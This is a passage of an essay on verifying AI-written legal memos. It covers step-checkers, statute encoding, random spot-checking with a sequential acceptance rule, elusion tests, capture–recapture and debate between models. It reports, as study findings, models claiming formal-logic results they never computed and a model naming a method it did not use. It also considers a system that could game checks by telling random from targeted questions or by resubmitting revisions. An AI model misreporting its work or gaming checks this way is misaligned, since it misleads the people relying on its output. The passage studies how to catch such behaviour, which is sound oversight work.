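GPT-4 also used the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the descriptions of the facts so that they contained enough to support the decision. The researchers screened the descriptions for hints about the outcome, but a lawyer advising a client before trial doesn't get facts chosen this way. In a more direct test, the checker correctly judged 85.7% of 160 steps that the researchers had labeled by hand. GPT-4 without the special training scored 83.5%.

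Human raters may need the court's answer too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators had the court's assessment in front of them when they rated models' reasoning steps in European Court of Human Rights cases. Someone checking a memo on an undecided dispute has no such assessment to consult.

*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the legal basis of each step. In its example, a model is asked whether a man can reclaim child support after learning that he is not the father. The model correctly answered yes, but it relied on Article 985 of China's Civil Code instead of Article 122, apparently because Article 985's subject, unjust enrichment, matched the question. LawThinker runs a check after every search for legal material, and the model cannot skip it. Some checks can establish what an article says by looking it up in a database of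 55,347 legal provisions. Others depend on a model to judge, for example, whether the article applies to the facts.

The lookups are strong evidence because they do not depend on the model's memory. The judgments are weaker evidence because the same model that wrote the draft makes them, though under separate instructions. Yang and colleagues argue that this separation keeps the checker from inheriting the draft's assumptions. That is plausible for assumptions the model made while drafting, but a misunderstanding of Article 985 that comes from its training would affect both the draft and the check.

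On 508 simulated legal tasks, LawThinker scored 24% higher overall than direct answers and 11% higher than methods that follow a fixed workflow. On three conventional sets of legal questions, average accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.3%. The gains were largest on formal requirements. The score for following the required format of a complaint rose from 71.4 to 87.7, while the score for citing the right law in civil judgments rose only from 17.3 to 23.2. The scores for the simulated tasks combine fixed rules with grading by GPT-4o, so they also depend partly on a model's judgment.

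### Translating the rule into code

A computer can check without error whether a conclusion follows from its premises, provided that someone has written the premises in a formal language. A simple encoding of the notice rule might be:

notice is timely if (date of notice − date of discovery) ≤ reasonable time.

Suppose a reasonable time for giving notice is six weeks. The program then returns "timely" if discovery was in September and "late" if it was in March. Both answers are logically valid, but a person still has to justify the date, the six weeks and the formula.

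Programmers have encoded statutes by hand for decades, and in 2021 Denis Merigoux and colleagues published Catala, a programming language for encoding them. Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions. Catala programs can keep that structure, which makes it easier to compare the code with the text. But the work is slow. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) cites Direct File, the US government's tax-filing system, which took more than two years and $16 million to build. Researchers have therefore tried to have AI systems write the encoding.

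A common test is the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), which contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. Its makers edited the sections to remove ambiguity, and translated everything by hand into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used the 100 cases that ask how much tax a person owes. An answer was right only if it matched to the nearest dollar. These are their results for GPT-5, with the last column calculated from the others:

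| How GPT-5 worked | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24% |
| Encoded the statute and the facts, and Prolog calculated | 53 | 13 | 34 | 20% |
| Did both, and answered only if the results agreed | 46 | 6 | 48 | 12% |
| Encoded only the facts, with the statute already encoded by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9% |

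When GPT-5 wrote the whole encoding, it gave fewer wrong answers, but mainly because many of its programs produced no answer. The answers it did give were only slightly more reliable than before. The large improvement came with five similar cases as examples and a hand-made encoding of the statute, which meant someone had already done the difficult part. In six cases in the third row, GPT-5 reached the same wrong amount by both routes, so agreement between the two is limited evidence that an answer is correct.

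Models from late 2026 write much better encodings, at least of tax forms. Han and colleagues had several models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each cell, and tested the code on returns written by accountants. GPT-6 completed 38% of returns without error when it worked directly from the 2025 instructions, and 66% when it could also search the web. When it first translated the forms into code, the figure was 95% on one attempt and 100% after repairs.

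The repairs relied on other tax returns for which the correct value of every cell was already known, so the system could identify exactly which function was wrong. No such answer key exists for a memo on late notice. Tax forms are also a favorable case because the officials who write them have already settled most questions of interpretation. Even a perfect score on the test returns does not rule out errors, because those returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the code. Each branch handles one alternative, such as a particular filing status, and an error in an untested branch would have gone unnoticed.

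Han and colleagues looked for hidden differences by sampling 50 cells and comparing Claude Opus 5.5's code with a version written by people. An AI system proved that the two versions were equivalent for 43 cells. For each of the other seven, it found an input on which they gave different results. Claude was wrong in six. In the seventh, the human programmers gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

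A faulty encoding can be hard to spot because it runs normally. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an attempt to have a model encode four short statements. The reviewers accepted all four encodings, one after three rounds of corrections, but found while preparing the paper that three were wrong. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, but the reviewers knew both the language and the purpose of the exercise.

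*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents one method for making an encoding easier to review. A model encodes a rule, translates the code back into English, and encodes the English again. A program then tests whether the two encodings are logically equivalent. On rules from two Texas codes, those that failed the test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but a pass is less informative, because a model that always takes "discovery" to mean learning the cause would produce two matching encodings of the same questionable reading.

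*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) instead compares encodings by different models. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts satisfying a formula, then found every combination on which two trees gave different results. Trees that looked very similar still disagreed on many cases, so reading them side by side would not have been enough to find the differences. Another model turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge without reading any code. For example, the models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans the police from using AI to categorize people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators also disagree.

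This would suit the invented memo well. Comparing several encodings might produce a case in which a buyer notices a symptom in March and learns its cause in September, which raises the question of whether the notice period has begun. The checker could then put that question to a lawyer. But the method finds only disagreements, so it would miss a mistake that all the models made.

Contracts and statutes also leave much unsaid, and a solver does not fill the gaps. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines clauses from real confidentiality agreements. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most lawyers might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers applied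 the strict standard to 400 existing examples, they found that 71 conclusions accepted by earlier annotators needed an unstated assumption. Even two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of the labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested five models that encoded the clauses for Z3, a solver. When Z3 decided the answers, accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. The models did better when they judged the encoded clauses themselves, up to 83.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they sometimes reported a result as coming from formal logic they hadn't carried out, and Z3's actual result was different. A checker who relies on a formal check therefore needs the solver's own output.

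Much of the research treats the accuracy of an encoding as a technical matter. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) notes that most automated methods focus on whether the code is well formed, consistent and able to run. Code can meet all three conditions and still misstate the law. The checker therefore needs to understand both the statute and the code, and fewer people can do that than can check a memo.

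### How small errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. For a 95% chance that the whole argument is right, each step would need about a 99.87% chance of being right.

Han and colleagues' tax returns show the effect. When Claude Fable 5.1 translated the 2025 forms in one attempt, its code got 93.9% of cells right but only 55% of whole returns. A single error can do even more damage if many results depend on it. GPT-5.5 wrote a wrong formula for the refund line on the 2024 form, which made every return with a refund wrong. Only 35.3% of returns were entirely correct, although 91.4% of cells were.

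Errors in legal reasoning are unlikely to be independent, which can leave more analyses free of errors. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, 78.4% of GPT-4o's steps were sound, and its responses averaged between five and six steps. If errors were independent, about 26% of responses would have had none. At least 44.5% had none, so the errors must have clustered in the same responses. For a memo with 40 steps that are each 98% reliable, the chance that every step is right could be as low as 20%, if no two errors ever occur together, or as high as 98%, if they always do. The 45% figure, which assumes independent errors, is a reasonable warning but a poor estimate for any particular memo.

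Many of the memo's 120 claims are background, and an error in one of them may not affect the conclusion. A good memo may also offer two arguments for the same conclusion. If the two were independent and each had a 45% chance of being sound, at least one would be sound about 70% of the time. Two arguments that both count from September are not independent, because both would be unsound if that starting date were wrong.

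Checking each step can recover much of the reliability lost as errors accumulate across an argument. Suppose an automated checker finds 87% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound steps, which is close to what Mishra and colleagues measured. In an argument of 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, it would find 0.7 real errors on average and wrongly flag about four sound steps. If someone then resolved every flag correctly, the chance that no error remained would rise from 45% to about 90%. That would be difficult, because the flags would often concern steps that only a specialist can judge.

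Smaller checks do not always make the work easier overall. Zhang and colleagues calculate when a series of small checks is better than one large check with the same total effort. The effort per check has to fall far enough to make up for the extra opportunities for mistakes. In their example, five small randomized checks of a matrix multiplication meet limits on both false passes and false rejections, while redoing the multiplication does not. They assumed the figures for mental effort, and nobody has measured them for legal steps. Confirming a date is surely much easier than reviewing a memo, but deciding what "discovery" means may be almost as hard as reviewing the whole memo.

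Steps also depend on one another for their meaning. To judge whether five weeks was reasonable, a reviewer has to take the September date as given. No5 argues that dividing work into stages gives little protection if each stage relies on an earlier step that nobody has inspected. A word can also change its meaning between steps. Suppose a court allowed six weeks from the first symptom, and the memo counts six weeks from the diagnosis. Only someone who reads the two steps together will notice that the two periods start from different events.

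### When each judge sees only one step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought tested what happens when nobody reads the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

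Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, and others whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. At least four people judged each step. The researchers accepted a main claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The test used 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, each with about four steps. Before seeing any evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the evidence, the method at its best setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose that setting after seeing the results. At another reasonable setting, the method rejected 12 true claims and accepted nine false ones.

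The results were so sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned toward accepting claims, rating most false ones more than 50% likely to be true. Combining several judgments helped only somewhat, and the best way to combine them was not known in advance.

In eight of the nine arguments that wrongly passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite China's ban on the film. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation states that evidence is missing. A written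 objection might have worked better. The memo has the same sort of gap because it leaves out March.

The experiment was small and exploratory. Ought's own employees wrote the claims and arguments, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. The results also did not show that splitting an argument into two levels worked better than showing judges the main claim with a few quotations. But film reviews are easier to understand than case law, and four steps are far fewer than 40, so a team of non-specialists judging a legal memo this way would probably disagree at least as much.

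In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four AI models judged claims on which the evidence conflicted. They were allowed to answer that it conflicted, but often chose a side anyway. Breaking down the evidence before answering corrected roughly half of these overconfident verdicts at best. It also led one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to report conflicts in one-sided evidence more often, with the rate rising from 9% to 20%. Unlike the judges in Ought's experiment, each model saw all of the evidence, but both studies suggest that dividing up a problem can change which mistakes judges make without removing most of them.

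### Choosing the issue and weighing the factors

Every step in a memo can be right even if the memo addresses the wrong issue. The buyer's contract might contain its own deadline for complaints, or the seller might have known about the problem with the compressor and concealed it. Either fact could matter more than the meaning of "reasonable time", but a review of the memo's steps would not test the author's choice of issue.

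When Shi and colleagues tested LegalReasoner without the stage that identifies the points in dispute, its agreement with the courts fell by 4.32 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much this choice matters. The full system had learned what the disputes were from judgments, which courts write after both sides have argued about what the case involves. A person checking a memo at the outset has only the client's story. A specialist with limited time does better to ask what other issues the facts might raise, before reading the memo, than to confirm another dozen steps.

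An AI system can also choose the right issue and miss the rule it needs. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) observe in *DAR* that models struggle to find the provision for a particular step when the rules are long and have many cross-references. They let models search the rules while working on difficult problems from *DeonticBench* (2026), which covers taxes, airline baggage, housing and immigration. The best results improved, but weaker models often got worse at the numerical problems while using far more computing. A checker who reviews only the steps on the page would miss a relevant exception three cross-references away.

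Another reason balancing tests are hard to break into steps is that the result depends on how the court weighs several factors, none of which is decisive. The elements of a statutory test must all hold, so one failed element defeats the claim. To decide whether five weeks was reasonable under a balancing test, a court might consider how experienced the buyer was, how hard the defect was to trace, and whether the delay harmed the seller. Two judges could agree about each factor and still reach opposite results because they weighed the factors differently.

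A checker can usefully verify the facts behind each factor. But the rule in Ought's experiment, that an argument is only as good as its weakest step, would wrongly reject the buyer's case here because the buyer was experienced, even if everything else strongly favored the buyer. Averaging the factors would be no better, since it would give them equal weight without any legal reason. A program could use other weights, but someone would have to choose them, and the statute's only guidance is the word "reasonable". Combining the factors is therefore the step a checker most needs to examine, but it cannot be divided further.

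## Spot-checking by random sample

A checker without time for all 120 claims might check some of them and rely on the rest if they find no errors. If the checker picks the claims at random, they can use basic probability to work out how much a clean result indicates about the unchecked claims.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose exactly one of the memo's 120 claims is false and the checker picks 20 at random. The probability that the sample includes the false claim is 20/120, or 1/6. Five times out of six, the checker reads only true claims and the error stays in the memo.

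The sample is more likely to include a false claim if there are three. It misses the first with probability 100/120. If it does, it misses the second with probability 99/119, and if it misses both, it misses the third with probability 98/118. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.58 that the sample misses all three, so it includes at least one about 42% of the time.

The checker also has to recognise a false claim when they read it. If they do so 90% of the time, the chance of catching a lone error falls from about 17% to 15%. This 90% is assumed and is probably too high for claims that only a specialist can judge.

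| Claims checked | Sample contains the only false claim | Checker also recognises it (90%) | Sample contains at least one of three false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 15% | 42% |
| 40 | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| 60 | 50% | 45% | 88% |
| 90 | 75% | 68% | 99% |
| 120 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

If a memo contains a single error, the chance of sampling it rises only in proportion to the number of claims checked. Spot-checks work much better when a memo has many errors. If 12 of the 120 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

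A checker who finds no errors in a random sample can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of a long list of claims is false, the probability that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean checks, the checker can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues call this the rule of three in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* and apply it to evidence in lawsuits, where 150 clean checks support a limit of 2% and 300 support a limit of 1%.

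If 20 randomly chosen claims all pass, the error rate could still be as high as 3/20, or 15%, by the rule of three (at 95% confidence). In a memo of 120 claims, that would be 18 false claims. The rule assumes a very long list, and an exact calculation for 120 claims lowers the limit to 15 false claims. The rule also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker recognises only 90% of errors, the limit rises from 15% to 3/(0.9 × 20), or about 17%.

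Even a very low error rate would not show that the memo's conclusion is right, because the rate counts every claim equally and the conclusion may depend entirely on one of them. If 119 of the 120 claims are true, the error rate is 0.8%. But if the false claim is that this statute governs the sale, the other 119 are little help to the company. Williams similarly says that one invented citation in a court brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the documents in a large review.

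### Turning passed checks into evidence

A stricter test asks whether the memo contains any false claim at all. Zhang and colleagues give a rule for deciding when a series of random checks is enough to answer that. The checker first lists every claim that has to be true. In each round the checker draws one claim at random from the whole list, asks the AI system for the supporting material, and compares it with the original records. A failed check ends the review and the checker rejects the memo. A passed check adds to a running total of evidence, which starts at 1:

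new evidence = old evidence × 1 / (1 − c(1 − q)).

Here q is the false-pass bound, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes when the memo contains a false claim. If one claim in 120 is false, a random draw misses it 119 times out of 120, so q = 119/120. The checker's reliability, c, is the lowest chance that the checker performs a check correctly. If c = 0.9, then c(1 − q) = 0.9/120 = 0.0075. Each passed check then multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − 0.0075), an increase of about 0.76%.

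The checker also chooses δ (delta), the highest tolerable chance of accepting a memo that contains a false claim, and accepts the memo once the evidence reaches 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Each passed check increases the evidence by 0.76%, so reaching the threshold takes 398 passed checks.

The evidence works like a gambler's stake that starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1/0.9925 with each passed check, and drops to zero if a check fails. If the memo contains a false claim, each check passes with a probability of at most 0.9925, so the average stake never rises above 1. The stake therefore can't reach 20 more than one time in 20, because a gambler who stopped there would then average more than 1. This means a memo with a false claim reaches the threshold at most 5% of the time. The limit holds even if the checker decides along the way when to stop, provided that accepting the memo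 still requires a stake of 20.

The AI system can't influence which claim the checker draws, and if the checker draws the false claim, the records contradict that claim whatever the AI says. A misleading answer could still cause the checker to misread the records, so c must describe the checker's reliability against the most confusing answer the AI could give, including one that is accurate but hard to follow.

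But 398 checks is more than three times the 120 needed to go through the whole list once. A single pass with c = 0.9 would still miss a lone error 10% of the time, double the chosen limit. A second pass by someone whose mistakes were independent of the first checker's would bring this down to 1%, for a total of 240 checks. Random draws require more checks because each checked claim goes back on the list, so some claims come up repeatedly before others come up at all.

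Zhang and colleagues find the same problem in a conference schedule with 100 requirements, which needs 332 passed checks even if every check is drawn at random. Their method is practical when a single check can expose an error anywhere in the work, as in their matrix multiplication example, where each random test has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong result. Legal memos have no comparable test, because confirming the date of a letter gives almost no information about the other 119 claims.

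The rule can also reject sound memos, because the checker might fail a true claim by mistake. With c = 0.9, the lower bound on a sound memo's chance of passing all 398 checks is practically zero. Raising that bound to 80% would require a checker who performed about 99.94% of checks correctly. In practice, a sensible checker would recheck a claim before failing it, which makes each check more reliable but slower.

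### What the guarantee assumes

The list of claims has to be complete, because the checker can't draw a claim that isn't on it. The missing controlling decision is not one of the memo's 120 claims, so no number of draws would reveal it. The checker could add a line such as "No controlling decision contradicts the memo's conclusion", but would then need a way to check that line. In the scheduling example, the organizer writes the list from the schedule before questioning the AI, so that the AI's answers cannot change it.

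The records also must not change during the review, and the checker needs the originals. Comparison with a copy of an opinion supplied by the AI would prove little. Even comparison with the original establishes only what the source contains, not whether it is right.

Spot-checking also requires each claim to be definitely true or false. The memo's reading of "discovery" may be neither, and sampling more claims would not change that.

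The assumption about the checker is probably the hardest to meet. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate is not enough, because c has to hold for whichever claim is false. Suppose a memo makes 120 claims, and a non-specialist judges the 108 factual ones perfectly but would approve any of the 12 about law. This person is 90% reliable on average, but if the one false claim is about law, they will accept the memo however many draws they make.

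The 5% is the chance of accepting a faulty memo, so a memo that reaches the threshold isn't necessarily 95% likely to be right. That likelihood also depends on what share of memos were faulty to begin with. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of faulty memos and all sound ones. If half the memos are faulty, about 5% of the accepted ones will be. If nine in ten are faulty, about 31% of the accepted ones will be.

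The guarantee covers one review of one fixed memo. If the AI corrects an error, the checker has to start again from 1, and the 5% limit applies separately to the new review. A system that kept submitting faulty revisions would therefore have more chances to get one accepted. Over ten independent reviews, each with a 5% chance of false acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one faulty version would be about 40%.

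### Random and targeted checks

Most experienced lawyers would check the claims that looked wrong or mattered most rather than pick claims at random, and they would usually be right to. Suppose the 20 claims a lawyer chooses have a 60% chance of including the one false claim. If the lawyer has a 90% chance of recognizing the false claim when checking it, they will catch it 54% of the time, compared with 15% for a random sample of the same size.

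The 60% is itself a judgment, and a checker who could not have written the memo may judge badly. A checker who expects AI errors to be invented cases might spend all 20 checks on citations when the error is in how the memo applies the rule. If the chosen claims have only a 5% chance of including the error, the success rate drops to 4.5%. A random sample is less effective than good judgment, but it gives every claim the same chance of being checked, including those that look fine.

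Targeted checks also give no direct estimate of how many errors remain, because the checker looked where errors were likely. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a human expert reviewed 500 items from a set of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. The set was enriched with suspect cases, and the expert found errors in 190 items, or 38%. According to the paper, this is not an estimate of how common errors are overall. Similarly, a lawyer who finds four errors among the ten most doubtful claims in a memo should not conclude that 40% of the memo is wrong, or that a memo is sound after checking only ten easy claims.

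The checker can combine random and targeted checks. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the checker decides in advance what share of rounds will use a random draw and follows up suspicions in the others. Every passed check then adds the same small amount of evidence, calculated only from the random share. If half the rounds are random, the checker needs 798 passed checks for the memo instead of 398. The AI system must not be able to tell a random question from a targeted one, or it could take more care with one kind than the other.

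A simpler mixture suits a memo better. Ahmadia and colleagues describe stratified sampling, in which the checker divides the material into groups and samples each separately. Suppose 30 of the 120 claims directly support the conclusion and the other 90 are background. The checker could review all 30 and a random ten of the rest. A lone error among the 30 would escape only if the checker failed to recognise it, while one in the background would have a 1 in 9 chance of being checked. The checker can still estimate the total. If two of the 30 and one of the ten were wrong, the best estimate would be 2 + 9, or 11 errors in the memo. Choosing the 30 is the hard part, since a non-specialist may not know that a claim about the date of a statute decides the case.

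### Whether statistics apply to a single document

Williams objects to applying statistics to AI-generated documents at all. Statistics work well for document review in large lawsuits, where lawyers use software to find the relevant files. The set of files is fixed, a person can judge a sample at reasonable cost, and courts accept a rate as the measure of success. Williams argues that a generated document has none of these advantages. It is one piece of writing, not a sample from a space of possible writings, so a judgment about it does not generalise.

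Zhang and colleagues' result answers part of this objection. The randomness in their protocol comes from the checker's choice of claims, not from how the AI produced the memo. Once the memo is finished, its 120 claims are a fixed set, like the files in a lawsuit, so the checker can sample them and draw valid conclusions about this memo without assuming it is typical of the AI system's output.

Williams is still right that those conclusions apply only to the memo. Twenty clean checks provide very little evidence about the next document from the same system, which would require a test over many past matters. The objection about effort also holds for claims that take as much work to judge as they took to produce. The protocol's arithmetic gives Williams some support too, because statistics can in principle establish that a memo contains no false claims, but doing so with random draws takes more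 work than reading the whole memo.

### Sampling what a search left out

None of these samples would find the missing decision, because they are all drawn from the memo. Document review has a way to sample for what was missed. In US civil cases, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, sometimes from collections of millions of files. Lawyers select the files that seem relevant, then check a random sample of the rest. This check is called an elusion test, and the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

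Lawyers need such tests because they are poor judges of how much they have missed. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they were finding about 20%.

However, a low elusion rate can be misleading. In one of Ahmadia and colleagues' examples, 100,000 documents in a collection of a million are relevant. The review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and discards 900,000. An elusion rate of 5% means that 45,000 relevant documents are among the discards, so the review has found only 55% of the relevant documents. When the discard pile is this large, even a tiny share of it can outnumber the relevant documents found.

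*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case reproduced on FindLaw, describes a random-sample check of discarded documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 662,502 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set would contain about 530 relevant documents. O2COOL then asked for one more search, using the words "neck" and "fan" with either of two people's names. The search returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

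The special master, appointed by the court to handle evidence disputes, thought this raised questions about the test's reliability. But the sample covered only about 0.4% of the pile, so it had roughly an 89% chance of missing all 28 documents even if Deal Genius did everything properly. The sample had correctly indicated that hundreds of documents might be missing, and finding some of them took a targeted search. The special master ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

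The sample size was conventional. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" in the field on 2,399 documents, the number needed for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. But finding two relevant documents in a sample of this size is consistent with there being anywhere from about 70 to 2,000 in the whole collection. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that a sample of 2,400 may identify a major failure but "cannot guarantee success".

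Elusion tests can also sample the wrong set of documents. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents using software that learned from their decisions. A sample of the software's discards contained no relevant documents, so by that test the team had found 100% of the relevant material. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified them, and the estimate fell to 64%.

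Most of the difference came from documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The elusion test did not cover these because it sampled only what the software had set aside. The 64% is imprecise because it is based on only 73 documents the expert found relevant, but chance alone could not plausibly explain the gap between it and 100%. The expert was also fallible, and changed ten decisions from not relevant to relevant after seeing an AI system's reasons. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cites an earlier comparison in which sampling only the discards overstated the share of relevant documents found by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. It also describes two large cases, one involving Uber and one over insulin prices, in which courts required samples from the rejected and accepted documents as well. Its author advises parties who request documents, and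 those parties benefit from stricter tests.

### Finding a missing authority

An AI system can miss a controlling decision because its search never returned the case, or because it found the case and wrongly dismissed it. To test for both errors, the checker needs a list of everything the system could have used, which can come from a database but not from the memo alone.

Suppose a database contains 400 decisions that cite the notice statute, and the memo uses 15 of them. The checker could read a random 60 of the other 385. If none of those 60 mattered, the rule of three would put the share of important decisions below about 5%, which still allows for up to 19. If only one of the 385 mattered, the sample would have about a 16% chance of including it, which is the same problem as finding a lone false claim, but with a longer list.

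The checker can do much better here by narrowing the list. Only certain courts can issue a controlling decision, and the database records which court decided each case. If 12 of the 385 decisions come from the state's highest court, the checker can read all 12. In the invented example, one of them is the missing decision, and even a non-specialist would probably see why it matters. The narrowed list could still miss a controlling decision, since a court may have interpreted the same words in another statute or cited this statute under an old section number, and an intermediate appeals court's decisions may also bind the trial court.

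Using modelling and two sets of documents, Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, found that the documents a search missed were unlikely to contain topics that the found documents did not already cover, even when the search found only a moderate share. This is a reason to worry less about missed documents, and it makes sense for business records, where several emails may report the same event. A lower-court case cannot replace a controlling decision, however, because it does not have the same authority. But later decisions often cite the controlling one, so a checker who reads the recent cases on the statute and follows their citations has several chances to find an important older decision. A decision from last month may not have been cited yet, so the checker could miss it this way.

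### Estimating what two searches both missed

Comparing the results of two searches for the same thing can help estimate how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the AI system finds 12 relevant decisions on late notice, and a librarian searching separately finds ten. Eight decisions appear on both lists, so together they have found 14. The librarian found eight of the AI's 12, or two-thirds. If the librarian's search was equally likely to find any relevant decision, its ten decisions are also about two-thirds of the total. The total is then about 15, and both searches missed about one. In general, if the searches find a and b items and m of them are the same, then

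estimated total = (a × b) / m.

If the two lists had shared only four decisions, the estimate would have been 30. The searches would have found 18 of these and missed about 12. A small overlap is therefore a sign that many decisions are still missing. The estimate is rough with lists this short, because one more or one fewer shared decision can change it noticeably.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that finding a decision in one does not make it more likely to turn up in the other. Legal searches often violate this assumption because some cases are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 relevant decisions, ten famous and ten obscure, and each search has a 90% chance of finding each famous one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each search finds ten decisions and the two share 8.2. The formula gives a total of about 12, which suggests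 that the searches have found nearly everything, but they have missed about eight decisions, almost all of them obscure.

Two AI searches are especially likely to have the same gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked AI models and human experts to identify the limitations of cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones. A list of relevant cases that two models agree on may therefore be no more complete than a list from one.

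Adding a person can help. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and AI models selecting studies for a research review. Of 316 eligible studies, seven appeared in only one set, always a human one, and six of those came from the same reviewer. The researchers confirmed eligibility only for studies that at least one of the original workflows had put forward, so they could not count the studies that everyone had missed. The overlap among the nine sets is therefore weak evidence of how many there were.

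A checker who uses capture–recapture should do the division themselves. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which an AI system was told to use this method to estimate the number of unique documents across several sources. The system named capture–recapture in its answer but scaled up a small sample instead. It had already downloaded the data that would have shown the overlap but did not use them. A second attempt, with instructions to measure the overlap, came much closer to the true number.

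The estimate also gives only the number of missing decisions. A single missing decision could be a minor ruling from another state or the case that decides the dispute. For the checker of the late-notice memo, a second search is useful mainly because it might find the controlling decision. It is more likely to do so if it works differently from the first, for example by starting from the statute and the highest court's decisions instead of the AI system's description of the problem.

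## Using a second AI or an opponent to find the flaws

A lawyer who would never have thought of the missing decision on late notice can still see that it matters once someone produces it. A critic can therefore do the hardest part, finding the faults, and leave the checker to judge whether they are real. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for faults, and an AI system can look for them in any document.

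### Three ways to use a second model

The simplest arrangement is a critique. The checker gives the memo about the refrigeration system to a second model, asks for a list of faults, and checks each one. If the model objects, for example, that "The state's highest court found one month too long", the checker can look up the decision.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one model argues that the company gave notice in time and the other that it was late. The second points out that staff noticed the temperature drifting in March. The first replies that the drift was too slight to suggest a defect, and the second then quotes a maintenance log. Now the judge only has to interpret the log, which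 is much easier than assessing the whole memo.

The checker can also put the original question to another model without showing it the memo. If the answers match, the checker accepts them, and if they differ, a person reviews the question.

Here is what each arrangement could do with the memo's four defects, assuming that the models can search a legal database:

| Defect | Critique | Debate | Independent answer |
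|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The critic finds it by looking it up | The opponent exposes it if the argument relies on it | The second answer probably does not cite it |
| Misrepresented authority | The critic finds it by reading the case | The opponent quotes what the court really held | The second answer may describe the case differently |
| Missing controlling decision | The critic finds it only by searching for it | The opponent has a strong reason to search, because the decision could win the debate | The conclusions may differ if the second model finds it |
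| Counting from September | The critic may question the date | The opponent needs the March date to argue that notice was late | The conclusions differ only if the second model counts from March |

A debate seems best suited to the last two defects because its rules require one side to argue that notice was late. But the models may not argue both sides equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If both models interpret "discovery" as learning the cause, the one assigned to argue for March may do so poorly.

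### When a critic helps

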